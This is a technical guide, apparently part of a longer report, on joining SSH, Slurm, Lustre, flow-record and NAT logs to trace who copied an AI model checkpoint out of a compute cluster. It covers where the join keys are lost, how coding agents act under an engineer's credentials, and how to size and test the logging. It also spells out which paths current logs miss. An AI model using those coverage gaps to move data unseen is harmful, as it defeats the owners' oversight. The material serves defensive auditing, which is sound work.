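Neither refusal includes Dana's name. An auditor can find it by matching the process number to the one in the "Disconnected" line. The server doesn't write that line until Dana disconnects, but at VERBOSE it also logs the number of the process it starts for each user.

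A refusal often has a harmless cause. Lewis (2016), in *Why is my SSH port forwarding failing all of a sudden?*, found the same message while troubleshooting a tunnel that had stopped working. With a dynamic forward, a browser may request connections to dozens of hosts to display one page, and each host outside the permitted list produces another refusal message.

The notebook connection leaves no line in the log, but the restriction means that any successful forward must have gone to one of two ports on `dash01`, rather than to any machine the login node can reach. The proxy on `dash01` can show what Dana did, and adding the LogVerbose line would also record the time of each request.

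Dropping `ssh -J` will annoy people who use it to reach compute nodes, and some code editors need forwarding to connect to the cluster. An owner can move these uses to a separate gateway with its own `PermitOpen` list. Setting `MaxSessions 0` there blocks all shells, commands and file transfers on the gateway itself but still allows forwarding. Lefevere did something similar on the bastion by replacing the users' shell with a harmless program, `/bin/cat`. Users can't run their own relay software on a gateway without shells, so the `PermitOpen` list is much harder to get around there than on a login node.

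## Linking the records to a person and a job

To name the user behind a refused port forward, an auditor has to match a process number in one line to a name in another, and both lines are in the same log. Following a checkpoint from a login to an address outside the cluster means matching lines from half a dozen systems that share few fields. A join key is a value that appears in two logs and lets an auditor match their lines. No key lasts the whole way:

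| Key | Where it starts | How far it travels | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account name and numeric user ID | The owner's user directory | Every machine that uses the directory, Slurm, shared storage | Shared accounts; containers that run as root; services with their own user names |
| Login ID and audit session number | The login program | Every process that descends from the login, on one machine | The scheduler; an SSH connection to another machine |
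| Process ID | The kernel | Events on one machine | The end of the process, after which the kernel may reuse the number |
| Control group | Slurm, Kubernetes or Teleport | All of a job's or session's processes on one machine | The end of the job or session, when the group disappears |
| Slurm job ID | slurmctld | Accounting, control-group names, Lustre's jobstats | The network, because packets don't contain it |
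| Kubernetes pod ID | The API server | The node, control-group names, process events | The network; the pod's deletion, unless a log kept the ID |
| Source address and port | The machine that opens the connection | Both ends of one connection, and flow records along it | Address translation, proxies, SSH port forwarding |
| Time | Each machine's clock | Every log | Clocks that disagree; moments when several things happen at once |

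The same person may have a different identifier in each system. Dana, for example, may be `dana` in Slurm, 1042 in Lustre and `dana@example.org` in Kubernetes, so the owner needs a table of who had which name and number. The table should include dates, because an administrator may give an old number to a new employee.

### What the scheduler cuts off

Linux attaches two numbers to each login. The login ID (`auid` in audit records) is the numeric ID of the account that logged in, and the audit session number (`ses`) identifies the particular login. *PAM_LOGINUID(8)*, the Linux-PAM manual page for the module that sets the login ID, says to use the module for programs where a session begins, such as `sshd` and `crond`, but not for `sudo` or `su`. A user's login ID therefore stays the same after they switch to root. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a program with the right privilege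 can still change the login ID unless the administrator has made it immutable.

tlog's messages include the same session number as the audit records, so an auditor can go from a recording to the audited processes of that login. Session numbers start again when a machine reboots, so the auditor also needs the machine's name and the date.

A batch job doesn't inherit the login ID or session number, because its processes descend from slurmd. Both fields normally have the value 4294967295, which means "unset". *Looking for Ghosts in the Machine* (Campbell, 2015) shows a record like this from NERSC, in which `ifconfig` ran as root with no login ID, session number or terminal. In a record from Dana's job, the ordinary user ID would still be 1042, so an auditor would know whose account the job used but not which login submitted it. The Slurm job ID identifies that login if the terminal recording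 contains the `Submitted batch job` line.

Common hardening rules for Linux's auditing system record only processes that have a login ID, which excludes routine activity by system services. On a compute node, those rules would also discard almost everything that batch jobs do. Owners who reuse their login-node rules on compute nodes should check them for this requirement.

An auditor can trace cron jobs to a user more easily than Slurm jobs. A command that cron starts on the login node has the user's login ID, but a new session number.

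Slurm can link a user's SSH session on a compute node to a job. SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt* describes a module that moves the session's processes into a special step of the user's running job. The module also logs the process ID and job ID, as in "Process 3864 adopted into job 223952" from SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt not adopting on Ubuntu 16.04*. If the user has several jobs on the node, the job it selects may be a guess. The auditor should also look for the final "adopted" line, because a log can contain both IDs without it. The log in *pam_slurm_adopt malfunct after slurm upgrade to 25.11* does, and stops partway through the attempt.

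Even the user ID may not identify who ran a process in a Kubernetes container, but the pod ID links the process to the API server's audit log.

The name of a control group usually contains the Slurm job ID or the pod ID. An agent that records process events should save this name and not just the kernel's number for the group, because nobody can look up the number once the job ends.

### What address translation cuts off

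Compute nodes usually have private addresses, which aren't routed on the internet. *Open Science, Open Security* (Campbell, 2014) called this standard design for clusters. When a job contacts an outside server, a gateway replaces the node's address and port with its own public address and another port. If a node at 10.20.2.7 connects from port 40112, the outside server might see 198.51.100.4, port 61877. Hundreds of nodes can share that public address.

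Suppose an outside company reports a suspicious upload from 198.51.100.4. To find the node, the owner needs the exact time and client port of the connection from the company, and the gateway's translation log. Many server logs omit the client port, and when they do, the auditor has to match by destination and time alone. The owner can avoid most of this trouble by collecting flow records on the inner side of the gateway, where the traffic still has the node's own address.

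Proxies and SSH port forwards hide the original address in the same way. A node can also have several addresses. Lustre may log the node's InfiniBand address while flow records contain its Ethernet address, so the owner needs a list that matches the two.

### Process events and flow records

Process events and flow records are useful on every path because neither depends on the tool the user chose. Process events come from the kernel of the machine where the work runs, so they include programs that a batch job starts when nobody is logged in. They can also link a program, and therefore its job, to the network address the program contacted.

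NERSC collected these events with Linux's auditing system. To limit the load, Campbell's team recorded only selected system calls, mainly those for gaining privileges, using the network and changing sensitive files. In early tests, the overhead was about 0.5% for an average user's activity. Logging every file that a training job opens would probably add more overhead.

The raw records are awkward to join because one event can consist of up to ten of them, each with 10 to 30 fields. NERSC's software merged them into a single line and translated numeric IDs into names on the machine where the event happened, since another machine might translate them differently. It then sent the lines to another machine for analysis alongside the SSH and network logs. By 2015 NERSC's SSH logs alone came to 30–50 million lines a day from more than 400 systems, so the records have to be joined automatically.

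Flow records come from routers, firewalls or network monitors such as Zeek. Each record holds a connection's addresses, ports, start and end times and byte counts. An SFTP download, an rsync copy, a forwarded port and an upload from a Python library each produce one, which takes up a few hundred bytes at most even if the connection carried 140 GB.

An auditor needs to know a few things before trusting the byte counts:

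- Some routers examine only a sample of packets, so their totals are estimates.
- Devices often split a long connection into several records, and programs often upload a large file over several connections at once. The auditor has to add these up.
- The count normally includes packet headers. With ordinary 1,500-byte packets and encryption, a 140 GB file produces about 145 GB of traffic.
- Traffic that never passes the device, such as copies between compute nodes over InfiniBand, is missing.

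A flow record gives the byte count but not the user, so the auditor has to get the user from a process event, which has no byte count. Teleport's sample network event contains the source address but not the source port, and an auditd record of an outgoing connection normally contains only the destination, so the auditor has to match the records by node, destination and time. If two programs on one node contact the same server in the same second, the records may not show which of them sent the data.

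### A worked timeline

On 2 December 2026, Dana logs in to a recorded session and submits a job. It starts three hours later, reads the 140 GB checkpoint and sends about as much data to an outside address. These are the lines an auditor would collect, cut down to the important fields, with all times in UTC:

```
13:02:11  login01 sshd      [41300] Accepted publickey for dana from 10.20.0.14 port 52210
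13:02:11  login01 auditd    LOGIN pid=41300 auid=1042 ses=731
13:05:40  login01 tlog      session=731 "sbatch score.sh" "Submitted batch job 48377"
16:05:52  Slurm accounting  job=48377 user=dana uid=1042 node=gpu07 start
16:06:03  gpu07 process     job_48377 pid=88120 uid=1042 auid=unset "python run.py"
16:06:20  Lustre changelog  OPEN t=[0x200000401:0x2:0x0] u=1042 nid=10.20.2.7@tcp m=r--
16:30:00  Lustre jobstats   job=48377 read_bytes=140000000000
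16:31:07  gpu07 connect     pid=88120 to 203.0.113.50:443
16:50:58  gateway flow      10.20.2.7:40112 to 203.0.113.50:443 from 16:31:07 sent=145200000000
16:50:58  gateway NAT       10.20.2.7:40112 = 198.51.100.4:61877
```

| Log | Key that joins it to the others | Conclusion that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| SSH server | Starting point | The session came from 10.20.0.14, with one of Dana's keys |
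| Login record | Process ID 41300 | This login is the recorded one, and not another of Dana's |
| Terminal recording | Session number 731 | Someone in this session submitted the job |
| Slurm accounting | Job ID 48377 | The job had `gpu07` from 16:05 |
| Process event | Job ID, in the control-group name | Process 88120 belonged to this job |
| Lustre changelog | User ID, the node's address, time | The job opened this checkpoint |
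| Lustre jobstats | Job ID 48377 | The job read about as much data as the checkpoint holds |
| Connection event | Process ID 88120 on `gpu07` | `run.py` contacted the outside address |
| Flow record | Node, destination, time | About 145 GB left the cluster |
| Translation log | Inner address and port | The outside site's record of 198.51.100.4 refers to this connection |

The changelog join is one of the weaker ones, because the OPEN record has no job ID. If Dana had two jobs on `gpu07`, either could have opened the file. Slurm accounting can show whether this job was the only one on the node. The auditor also needs the file's creation record to get the file's name.

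All ten lines would look the same if Dana had done nothing wrong. The team might have hired a company to host the model and set up `score.sh` to upload each checkpoint that passes its tests. Or `run.py` might have read the checkpoint, saved 140 GB of the model's outputs and uploaded those to a research partner. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs the approval for the transfer, the version of `run.py` that ran and, if the recipient cooperates, a hash of the uploaded file.

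Nor do the records prove that Dana was at the keyboard. They show that somebody used Dana's key from a particular address.

### Shared service accounts

If `score.sh` had run under `svc-eval`, an account that eight engineers share, the Slurm and Lustre records and the process events on `gpu07` would all show the same user, but not which engineer ran the script.

Records from the login node can still identify the person using a service account. If engineers log in as themselves and use `sudo` to switch to `svc-eval`, the process event for `sbatch` contains both the service account's user ID and the engineer's login ID. The accounting record will contain only `svc-eval`, so the auditor has to match the two records by time or by the job ID in the terminal recording. If engineers log in to `svc-eval` directly, each should have a separate SSH key. The server logs the key's fingerprint, which the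 auditor can then look up in a list of key owners.

When an automated test system submits jobs, the name of the person who triggered them is usually only in that system's log. A job can copy that name into Slurm's comment field, but any program that uses the account could write a different name there.

Cloud storage has a similar problem with shared roles. In an example investigation from 2026, AWS links events over about an hour and a half by their shared role, source address and a recurring value in the credentials field. These details are good evidence that the requests came from one machine, but they don't identify a person. AWS's *Monitoring and auditing with CloudTrail* (2026), for its machine-learning service SageMaker, describes a better option called trusted identity propagation. When it is turned on, the log entry includes the role and also the individual user's ID, in an `onBehalfOf`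 field.

### Coding agents that use an engineer's credentials

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to edit files and run commands. The *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a European supercomputer, notes that people already use agents to monitor and manage Slurm jobs, and that every command runs under the user's personal account. *AI Coding Tools at NERSC* gives the same warning. Even in the restricted mode that NERSC recommends, an agent can read whatever the user can read, so Dana's agent could open Dana's checkpoints.

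If Dana's agent had typed `sbatch score.sh`, the SSH, Slurm and Lustre lines in the timeline would be the same. On the login node, a process event would show the agent's program as an ancestor of `sbatch`, and the terminal recording would show the agent's screen, but neither would cover what happens after the job reaches the scheduler.

The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* policy prohibits agents from submitting jobs independently. NCAR's *Using Agentic Coding Assistants* tells users to approve each command themselves. Slurm's accounting wouldn't show whether anyone followed either rule.

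The University of Southern California's research computing centre, CARC, keeps a separate audit log of actions by Claude Code and Codex. CARC's *AI Coding Agents*, updated in July 2026, describes a check that runs before each shell or file action. The check allows the action, blocks it or asks the user, and logs the decision. It always prompts the user before an `sbatch` command runs and shows them the script. CARC tested the check with hundreds of artificial commands and more than sixty real tasks on the cluster. The log covers only the versions that CARC supports, but users can install their own.

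*Using Agentic AI on the Cluster*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, tells users to start the agent inside its own interactive Slurm job. This gives the agent's processes their own job ID and control group, though the institute doesn't present it as an audit measure. Jobs the agent submits would still look like the user's, but the requests to submit them would come from a compute node, which is a useful hint if the owner logs each request's source.

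#### Agents in access logs

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) observes that services often log an agent's requests exactly as they log the user's own. It recommends credentials that identify both the person and the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues against simply giving agents service accounts, because these tend to have long-lived credentials and permissions that nobody reviews. It proposes short-lived credentials that also specify the task and the permitted destinations.

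Some commercial services now mark agent activity. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists a field that marks the actor as an agent, another with the agent's session ID, and a third with the person who initiated the event. An auditor could answer most questions about a cluster job with those three fields, but Slurm has no standard equivalent.

Amazon's log includes the server's name for requests made through AWS's managed MCP servers, which let agents call outside tools (*Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol*, 2026). In the sample record for a file download, the engineer's role is still present, but the server's name has replaced the source address. An auditor can tell that an agent was probably involved, but no longer has the address to trace the request to a machine. If the agent instead runs an ordinary AWS command in a shell, the request uses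 the engineer's credentials and nothing marks it as an agent's. A batch job that uploads a file through a Python library would normally have no mark either.

The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (November 2025) said it was too early to tell whether identity systems for agents would work at scale. Problems increase when one agent hands work to another. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no standard ensures even that different organisations log such a chain of handoffs in compatible formats.

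Recording a person's approval has limits too. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) studied 121 documents about four coding agents, the platforms they work on and their providers' terms. The terms make users responsible for checking the output, but Farrag and Saber found no record that would show whether a user had done so. Similarly, a "yes" in CARC's log shows that Dana approved `score.sh`, but Dana may not have read it.

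### Detecting misuse automatically

Joined records can also reveal misuse that nobody has reported. *Unveiling User Behavior on Summit Login Nodes as a User* (2022) compared programs running on the login nodes of Summit, a US supercomputer, with its batch records. It found 41 users who ran programs there but had never submitted a job, which neither set of records would have shown alone. Their use of the login nodes broke good practice but wasn't necessarily malicious.

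Other researchers have used power readings. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) notes that job logs often give only a program's name, which may be as vague as "a.out", and tries to identify the work from a rack's power use. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026) combines power readings with Slurm's records. In one test, the system raised an alert when an idle node with no job appeared to draw an extra 130 watts for four hours. It also suppressed a false alarm when an ordinary job made a GPU node's power use jump. The extra power on the idle node was a simulated fault, so the method is promising for noticing unexplained work but has not yet been tested on misuse.

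The published false alarm rates vary enormously:

| Research | What it tried to detect | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanana (2024), in *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* | Unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, from GPU load and memory | 80% | 20% of legitimate GPU-heavy programs |
| *CryptoCatch* (2026) | Mining, from flow records and a test connection to the suspected server | F1 score of 0.99 for the flow classifier | Below 5%, against an industry average of about 30% |
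| *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026), first stage | Use of the I2P anonymity network, from flow statistics | 99.70% | 0.006% of normal flows |
| The same research, second stage | Data theft within that I2P traffic | 92.85% | 12.57% of legitimate sessions |

Tanana's false-alarm rate would be unworkable on an AI cluster, where almost every job is GPU-heavy. A cluster running 10,000 jobs a day would produce about 2,000 false alarms. CryptoCatch does better partly because it can contact a suspected server and check whether it uses a mining protocol. An auditor can't test a checkpoint upload this way, because a storage server accepts stolen and authorised files alike.

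The I2P results are the closest to Dana's case. Recognising a protocol was easy, but recognising a theft from traffic statistics was much harder. Suppose a cluster's users make 1,000 legitimate large uploads in a month and there is one theft. At the second stage's rates, the owner would get about 126 false alarms and probably an alert for the theft, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be correct. Rates on a real cluster will differ, but thefts are so rare that most alerts will be false even with a good detector.

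Joining the records before raising an alert leaves fewer events to review. An owner could limit alerts to jobs that opened a protected checkpoint and then sent more than, say, 10 GB to an address outside an approved list. Dana's job would still trigger an alert, whether or not the upload was authorised, but with fewer alerts somebody would have time to ask about it.

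## Choosing a set of logs and testing it

An alert on jobs that read a protected checkpoint and then send data out of the cluster needs several logs and fails if any of them is missing. Few owners can turn on every log at once, so it's better to start with a small set that covers every path, make sure it works, and add to it later.

### A minimum set and a stronger one

With the minimum set, an auditor can usually find out who started a piece of work and how much data left the cluster. The stronger set adds evidence of what programs did and which files moved.

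| Path | Minimum set | The stronger set adds | Main cost | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed commands | Terminal output, sent off the login node during the session | Process events on login nodes | Secrets in the recordings | What happens inside a single program |
| Exec commands and scripts | The text of each exec command | The programs that scripts start | Extra software, because OpenSSH doesn't log the text | What happens inside a single program |
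| Slurm jobs | Accounting, with `job_script` on | Process events on compute nodes; commit identifiers or image hashes | Several gigabytes of events a day; extra work for engineers | What the code did with data in memory |
| Kubernetes jobs | The API server's audit log, with the bodies of Jobs | Image digests, process events, a proxy that records `exec` sessions | Long log lines; a proxy to maintain | Sometimes, who ran a command in a shared container |
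| File transfers over SSH | The SFTP log at INFO; exec commands for rsync and older `scp` | A manifest, a gateway that hashes outgoing files, OPEN events on checkpoint storage | Minutes of hashing for each checkpoint | The contents of files encrypted before transfer |
| Port forwarding | The target of each local forward | A `PermitOpen` list and a web proxy with its own log | Users lose some forwards; new tests after each OpenSSH upgrade | Encrypted contents; where remote forwards lead |
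| Uploads by jobs | Flow records from the inner side of the gateway | Connection events and Lustre's jobstats | Staff time to match the records | The contents, unless the upload goes to a bucket the owner controls |

Setting `-l INFO` for SFTP and `job_script` in Slurm is the easiest place to start, because both are small configuration changes. Flow records should come next, since they cover every path out of the cluster. An owner who mainly worries about checkpoints and has no session recorder yet can add one last.

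Both sets also need synchronised clocks and a dated table of each person's account names and numbers.

### How much data to expect

The table assumes a cluster with 200 users and 20,000 Slurm jobs a day. The 20 KB a minute for terminal recordings is HashiCorp's estimate, and the 250 bytes for each file opened on Lustre is based on Buisson's advice. The other figures are round guesses that an owner should replace with local measurements.

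| Log | Assumptions | Volume per day |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal recordings | 200 users × 240 minutes × 20 KB | 960 MB |
| SSH logins and exec commands | 200 users × 50 connections × 6 lines × 150 bytes | 9 MB |
| Port forwards | 200 users × 500 connections × 150 bytes | 15 MB |
| SFTP | 200 users × 500 files × 2 lines × 150 bytes | 30 MB |
| Slurm accounting and scripts | 20,000 jobs × 8 KB | 160 MB |
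| Flow records | (20,000 jobs × 50 connections + 200 users × 5,000 connections) × 300 bytes | 600 MB |
| Minimum set, total | | About 1.8 GB |
| Process events | (20,000 jobs × 200 programs + 200 users × 5,000 programs) × 1 KB | 5 GB |
| Connection events | The same 2 million connections × 500 bytes | 1 GB |
| Lustre opens and closes, checkpoint storage only | 20,000 jobs × 20 files × 250 bytes | 100 MB |
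| Lustre jobstats | 1,000 running jobs × 288 samples × 500 bytes | 144 MB |
| Stronger set, total | | About 8 GB |

A manifest adds very little. At 300 bytes a file, 1,000 new checkpoint files a day would add 0.3 MB.

The total depends most on how many programs each job starts. A job that compiles software might start 5,000, and if every job did, process events alone would reach 100 GB a day. Logging file opens on the dataset storage would add 50 GB a day if jobs made 20 daily passes through ten million small images. If the 20,000 jobs ran on Kubernetes, the API server's audit log would replace the Slurm row. It would take up about 1.6 GB if each job logged the 80 KB that Franzil and colleagues measured for creating a Deployment.

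US federal rules offer a reasonable target for how long to keep the logs. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), a White House memo, requires federal agencies to keep logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for a year. A year of the stronger set takes up about 2.9 TB before compression.

Storage is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. A shortage of staff may be, judging by federal agencies' experience with an earlier, broader set of rules. According to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026), government auditors found that 20 of 23 agencies had missed an August 2023 deadline for advanced logging. The three main difficulties the agencies described were a lack of staff, technical problems and limits on sharing threat information.

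In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a reference design for logging, which Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* summarises. CISA warns against sending all logs to one analysis platform and treating that platform's processed copy as the only lasting record. On the example cluster, the owner could keep the original log lines in cheap storage where nobody can alter them, and load only the last six months into the search tool.

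### When logging fails

Sooner or later a log server will go down or a disk will fill up. Some products then give up the record, and others interrupt the user:

| System | What happens when it can't deliver the record | Effect on the user | What the owner may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERSC's SSH server | It discards events | None | Everything from the outage |
| Teleport, synchronous | It ends the session | Loses the shell | Very little |
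| Teleport, asynchronous | It keeps the recording on local disk and retries the upload | None, while there is disk space | A recording that someone alters or deletes before the upload |
| Boundary | It cancels the session if no worker can reach the recording storage | Can't work through Boundary | No activity goes unrecorded |
| Slurm | It queues accounting records, then discards them when the queue is full | None | Job and step records |

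#### Login nodes

Ordinary login nodes should keep working when the central log server is down, and store their logs locally until it returns. Otherwise, a fault in that server would stop 200 people from working and might lock out the administrators who need to fix it. However, an intruder with root access could delete the local copy, so the owner needs an alert when a login node stops delivering logs.

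Teleport's asynchronous mode works this way. Teleport recommends encrypting these recordings before they reach the disk, which makes tampering harder but doesn't prevent deletion. Each Teleport installation uses one mode for all its machines, so an owner who wants strict recording on only some machines has to run separate installations and link them.

Strict recording is still worth considering for accounts that can change permissions on the checkpoint storage. Those users could start long tasks inside `tmux`, a program that keeps a shell running after the connection ends, so a logging fault wouldn't stop them. Anything a task prints while nobody is connected may be missing from the recording.

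#### Transfer gateways

A transfer gateway should refuse new transfers when it can't log them. Most transfers can wait an hour, but if a file leaves unlogged, the owner may never be able to find out what it was. The gateway should check that logging works before each transfer starts, because stopping a 140 GB copy at 90% would annoy users and leave a partial file at the destination.

Boundary's rule fits a gateway well, although its recordings of large files take up a lot of space. OpenSSH doesn't stop an SFTP transfer when the log line is lost, so an owner who uses OpenSSH could have a small program send a test line to the central log every minute and close the service if the lines stop arriving.

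#### Training runs

A long training run should continue even if logging fails. Stopping a run on 1,000 GPUs for three hours wastes 3,000 GPU-hours, plus any work since the last checkpoint. The owner should instead make sure the records can be stored until logging works again.

Slurm queues accounting messages while the database is down, which gives the owner some time to fix it. If each of the day's 20,000 jobs produces eight messages, about 6,700 arrive an hour, and a queue with room for 20,000 would fill in three hours. According to SchedMD, slurmctld saves the queue to local storage when it shuts down and reads it back when it restarts. The owner can also run a second database daemon on another machine, but both daemons use the same database, so the second one doesn't help if the database itself fails.

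Process events also need temporary storage when the central log service is down. In *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) warn that compute nodes without disks have nowhere to keep logs during such an outage. A relay server with its own disk, close to the compute nodes, would solve this. If the available space looks likely to run out before the outage ends, the owner can hold back new jobs that read protected checkpoints and let running jobs finish.

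### Testing the logs

A log source can be connected and still be useless in an investigation. According to Help Net Security, CISA's examples include data that arrives too late, has unreliable timestamps or lacks key details. CISA provides a checklist for these problems, which also asks whether staff would notice if logging got worse. On a cluster, the simplest way to find out is to perform a harmless action on every path and look for the record:

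1. Agree on a date with the cluster's owner and with the staff who handle alerts.
2. Write down, for each action, which log should record it, which details it should include and how soon it should arrive.
3. Have a member of staff perform the actions from their own account, each with a unique label such as `logtest-04`, and note the times.
4. Give the labels to a second person, who looks for the records in the central store and not on the machine where the action took place.
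5. Check that each record arrived in time and leads to the right person.
6. Fix what failed, run those tests again and delete the test files.

| Path | Harmless action | Expected record |
|---|---|---|
| Typed command | Type `echo logtest-01` in a shell | The label appears during playback |
| Exec command | `ssh login01 /bin/true logtest-02` | The command's text, although it printed nothing |
| Script | Run a script that contains `/bin/true logtest-03` | A process event with the label (stronger set only) |
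| Slurm job | Submit a one-minute job named `logtest-04`, with a delayed start, and log out | The accounting record and the stored script |
| Kubernetes | Create a Job named `logtest-05`, then run `/bin/true logtest-05` in it with `kubectl exec` | Two audit events, both with the tester's name |
| SFTP | Download a 1 MB file named `logtest-06` | A "close" line with the path and the exact byte count |
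| Older `scp` and rsync | Download the same file with `scp -O`, then with `rsync` | Two exec commands with the path |
| Port forwarding | Open the page `/logtest-08` on `dash01` through a forward | The target in the SSH log and the page in the proxy's log |
| Upload by a job | Send a 1 MB test file to an outside bucket that the owner controls | A flow record of slightly more than 1 MB; with the stronger set, a connection event from that job |

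Five minutes is a reasonable limit for log lines to arrive, counted from when the system writes them. A flow record may appear only after the connection closes, and Boundary doesn't send a recording to storage until the session ends. When a fault interrupts an upload, Teleport can take about 35 minutes after the service returns to complete it, so a recording that is missing from an early search may still arrive. Playing the recording is also important, because Teleport's web list depends on a separate audit log and may not show a recording that exists.

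Three more tests cover likely weak points. The tester can repeat the Slurm job from a shared service account to see whether the records can still be traced to a person. If the alert threshold for large transfers is 10 GB, a job that reads an 11 GB dummy file from a protected directory and uploads it to the test bucket should trigger the alert. On a spare node, an administrator can block the connection to the log server for an hour and perform the labelled actions during the outage. The node should respond to the outage as the owner chose, and the tester can count the labels that arrive afterwards to see how many records were lost.

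#### What to repeat after an upgrade

| After a change to | Repeat | Possible cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH | Exec, SFTP, older `scp`, rsync, forwarding | New function names, which would break the LogVerbose line |
| Slurm | The batch job, including reading back its script | A changed accounting setting or database permission |
| Kubernetes or `kubectl` | Job creation and `kubectl exec` | Alerts that look for an old verb, as happened with WebSockets |
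| tlog, Teleport or the Linux kernel | Typed command, exec command, script | Kernel events that no longer reach the recorder |
| Lustre | Opening a test file on checkpoint storage | A rebuilt server with OPEN events off, the default |
| Clocks, firewalls or log forwarding | Every test | Late, misdated or missing records |

The SFTP and Slurm tests are easy to automate. If a program runs both every night and raises an alert when a record is missing, the owner will learn of a fault within a day.

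### What official guidance asks for

NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (2024) divides a cluster into access, management, computing and data storage zones. It puts login nodes and data transfer nodes in the access zone, and the scheduler, its job logs and the storage for all logs in the management zone. NIST calls the document a conceptual guide and not a checklist, and its description of the access nodes doesn't specify which exec commands, transfers or forwarded connections to log.

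Guo and colleagues give more detailed advice in the 2025 draft, which adapts NIST's general security controls to these clusters. They advise owners to log the management zone in the most detail, then the access zone, and to give the computing zone the lowest priority. They also recommend removing duplicate entries, because a parallel job can log the same event on hundreds of nodes.

The advice on duplicates is sound, but the order of priority doesn't suit an AI cluster mainly concerned with checkpoint theft. Batch jobs run in the computing zone, where a session recorder captures nothing, so giving that zone low priority leaves the largest gap in coverage. An owner could limit the volume by keeping all of a large job's process events from one node and only the events for programs that differ on the other nodes. Connection events should still come from every node, since any of them could send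 data out.

The draft's logging section doesn't mention exec requests, SFTP or port forwarding. Its file integrity control covers system software but not users' own files, so a manifest of checkpoints goes beyond that control.

Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version, with 60 adapted controls, on 4 May. The draft had referred readers to a 2021 White House memo for details of what to log. Vought cancelled that memo on 22 May because keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use had proved unworkable and too expensive for most agencies.

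The new memo has a shorter list of questions that an agency must be able to answer from its logs, including who performed an operation, which addresses and ports a connection used, which data someone accessed or changed, and how much data an incident affected. If someone copied a checkpoint, an investigator often couldn't answer any of these from a terminal recording. The memo doesn't mention schedulers or SSH, so a cluster's owner has to work out which logs contain the answers. It also rates each system by its weakest element, so wide coverage won't make up for poor retention.

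RAND, a US research institute, takes a different approach in its 2024 report on protecting model weights, written for security teams at leading AI companies, among others. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company, the report identifies 38 ways to attack the weights, considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, and defines five security levels with a rough benchmark for each. The levels can help an owner decide who needs the stronger set of logs, but they are too general for an administrator to use in deciding which Slurm or SSH settings to change.

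RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to the techniques behind the models and lists 44 ways to attack them. A log of file transfers would miss a technique that someone passed on in a short conversation or learned by looking at a screen.

### Privacy and secrets in logs

Sites have good reasons to collect less. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* discourages "logging for the sake of logging" and tells organisations to assess the purpose of each source. Terminal recordings and stored environments can contain passwords, access tokens and private messages. NERSC also records users' connections from its systems to other institutions, so it advises users not to connect to other sites that way.

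Recordings create another risk for an AI company. If someone can learn a valuable technique by looking at an engineer's screen, an archive of what every engineer saw is worth stealing. Anyone who can replay the recordings could read source code and experiment results that they have no permission to open directly.

The main argument for collecting more logs is that an owner who discovers a theft six months later can't go back and record it. However, most of what an auditor needs to trace a checkpoint is in short records of the user, path, byte count, destination and hash, none of which contain the text on anyone's screen. An owner who wants to protect privacy should keep these records and cut back on recordings and stored environments first.

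Short records can be sensitive too. A list of forwarded connections may include every website someone visited through the cluster, and an exec command may contain a password. But it's much easier to restrict access to a few kinds of short record than to find every secret in thousands of hours of terminal output.

A sensible compromise is to keep the short records for a year or more and delete recordings after, say, 90 days unless an investigation needs them. Federal agencies can't delete recordings that early if they count them towards the required logs, because the minimum retention periods apply. The owner can also require a second person to approve each replay, and log who watched which recording. At the highest level of Vought's scale, staff get access to logs only when they need it, and disposing of old logs requires two approvals.

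Teleport can have a language model summarise each recording, and the owner chooses the model's provider. If the provider is an outside company, it may receive any passwords or source code in the recording. CISA's design treats the output of such tools as derived data, so an auditor should check a summary against the original recording before relying on it.

NERSC's openness with its users is worth copying. Campbell reports that each major group at the centre could help design the centre's SSH server and review its code. Staff announced the change by email and at user meetings, and offered the source code to anyone interested.
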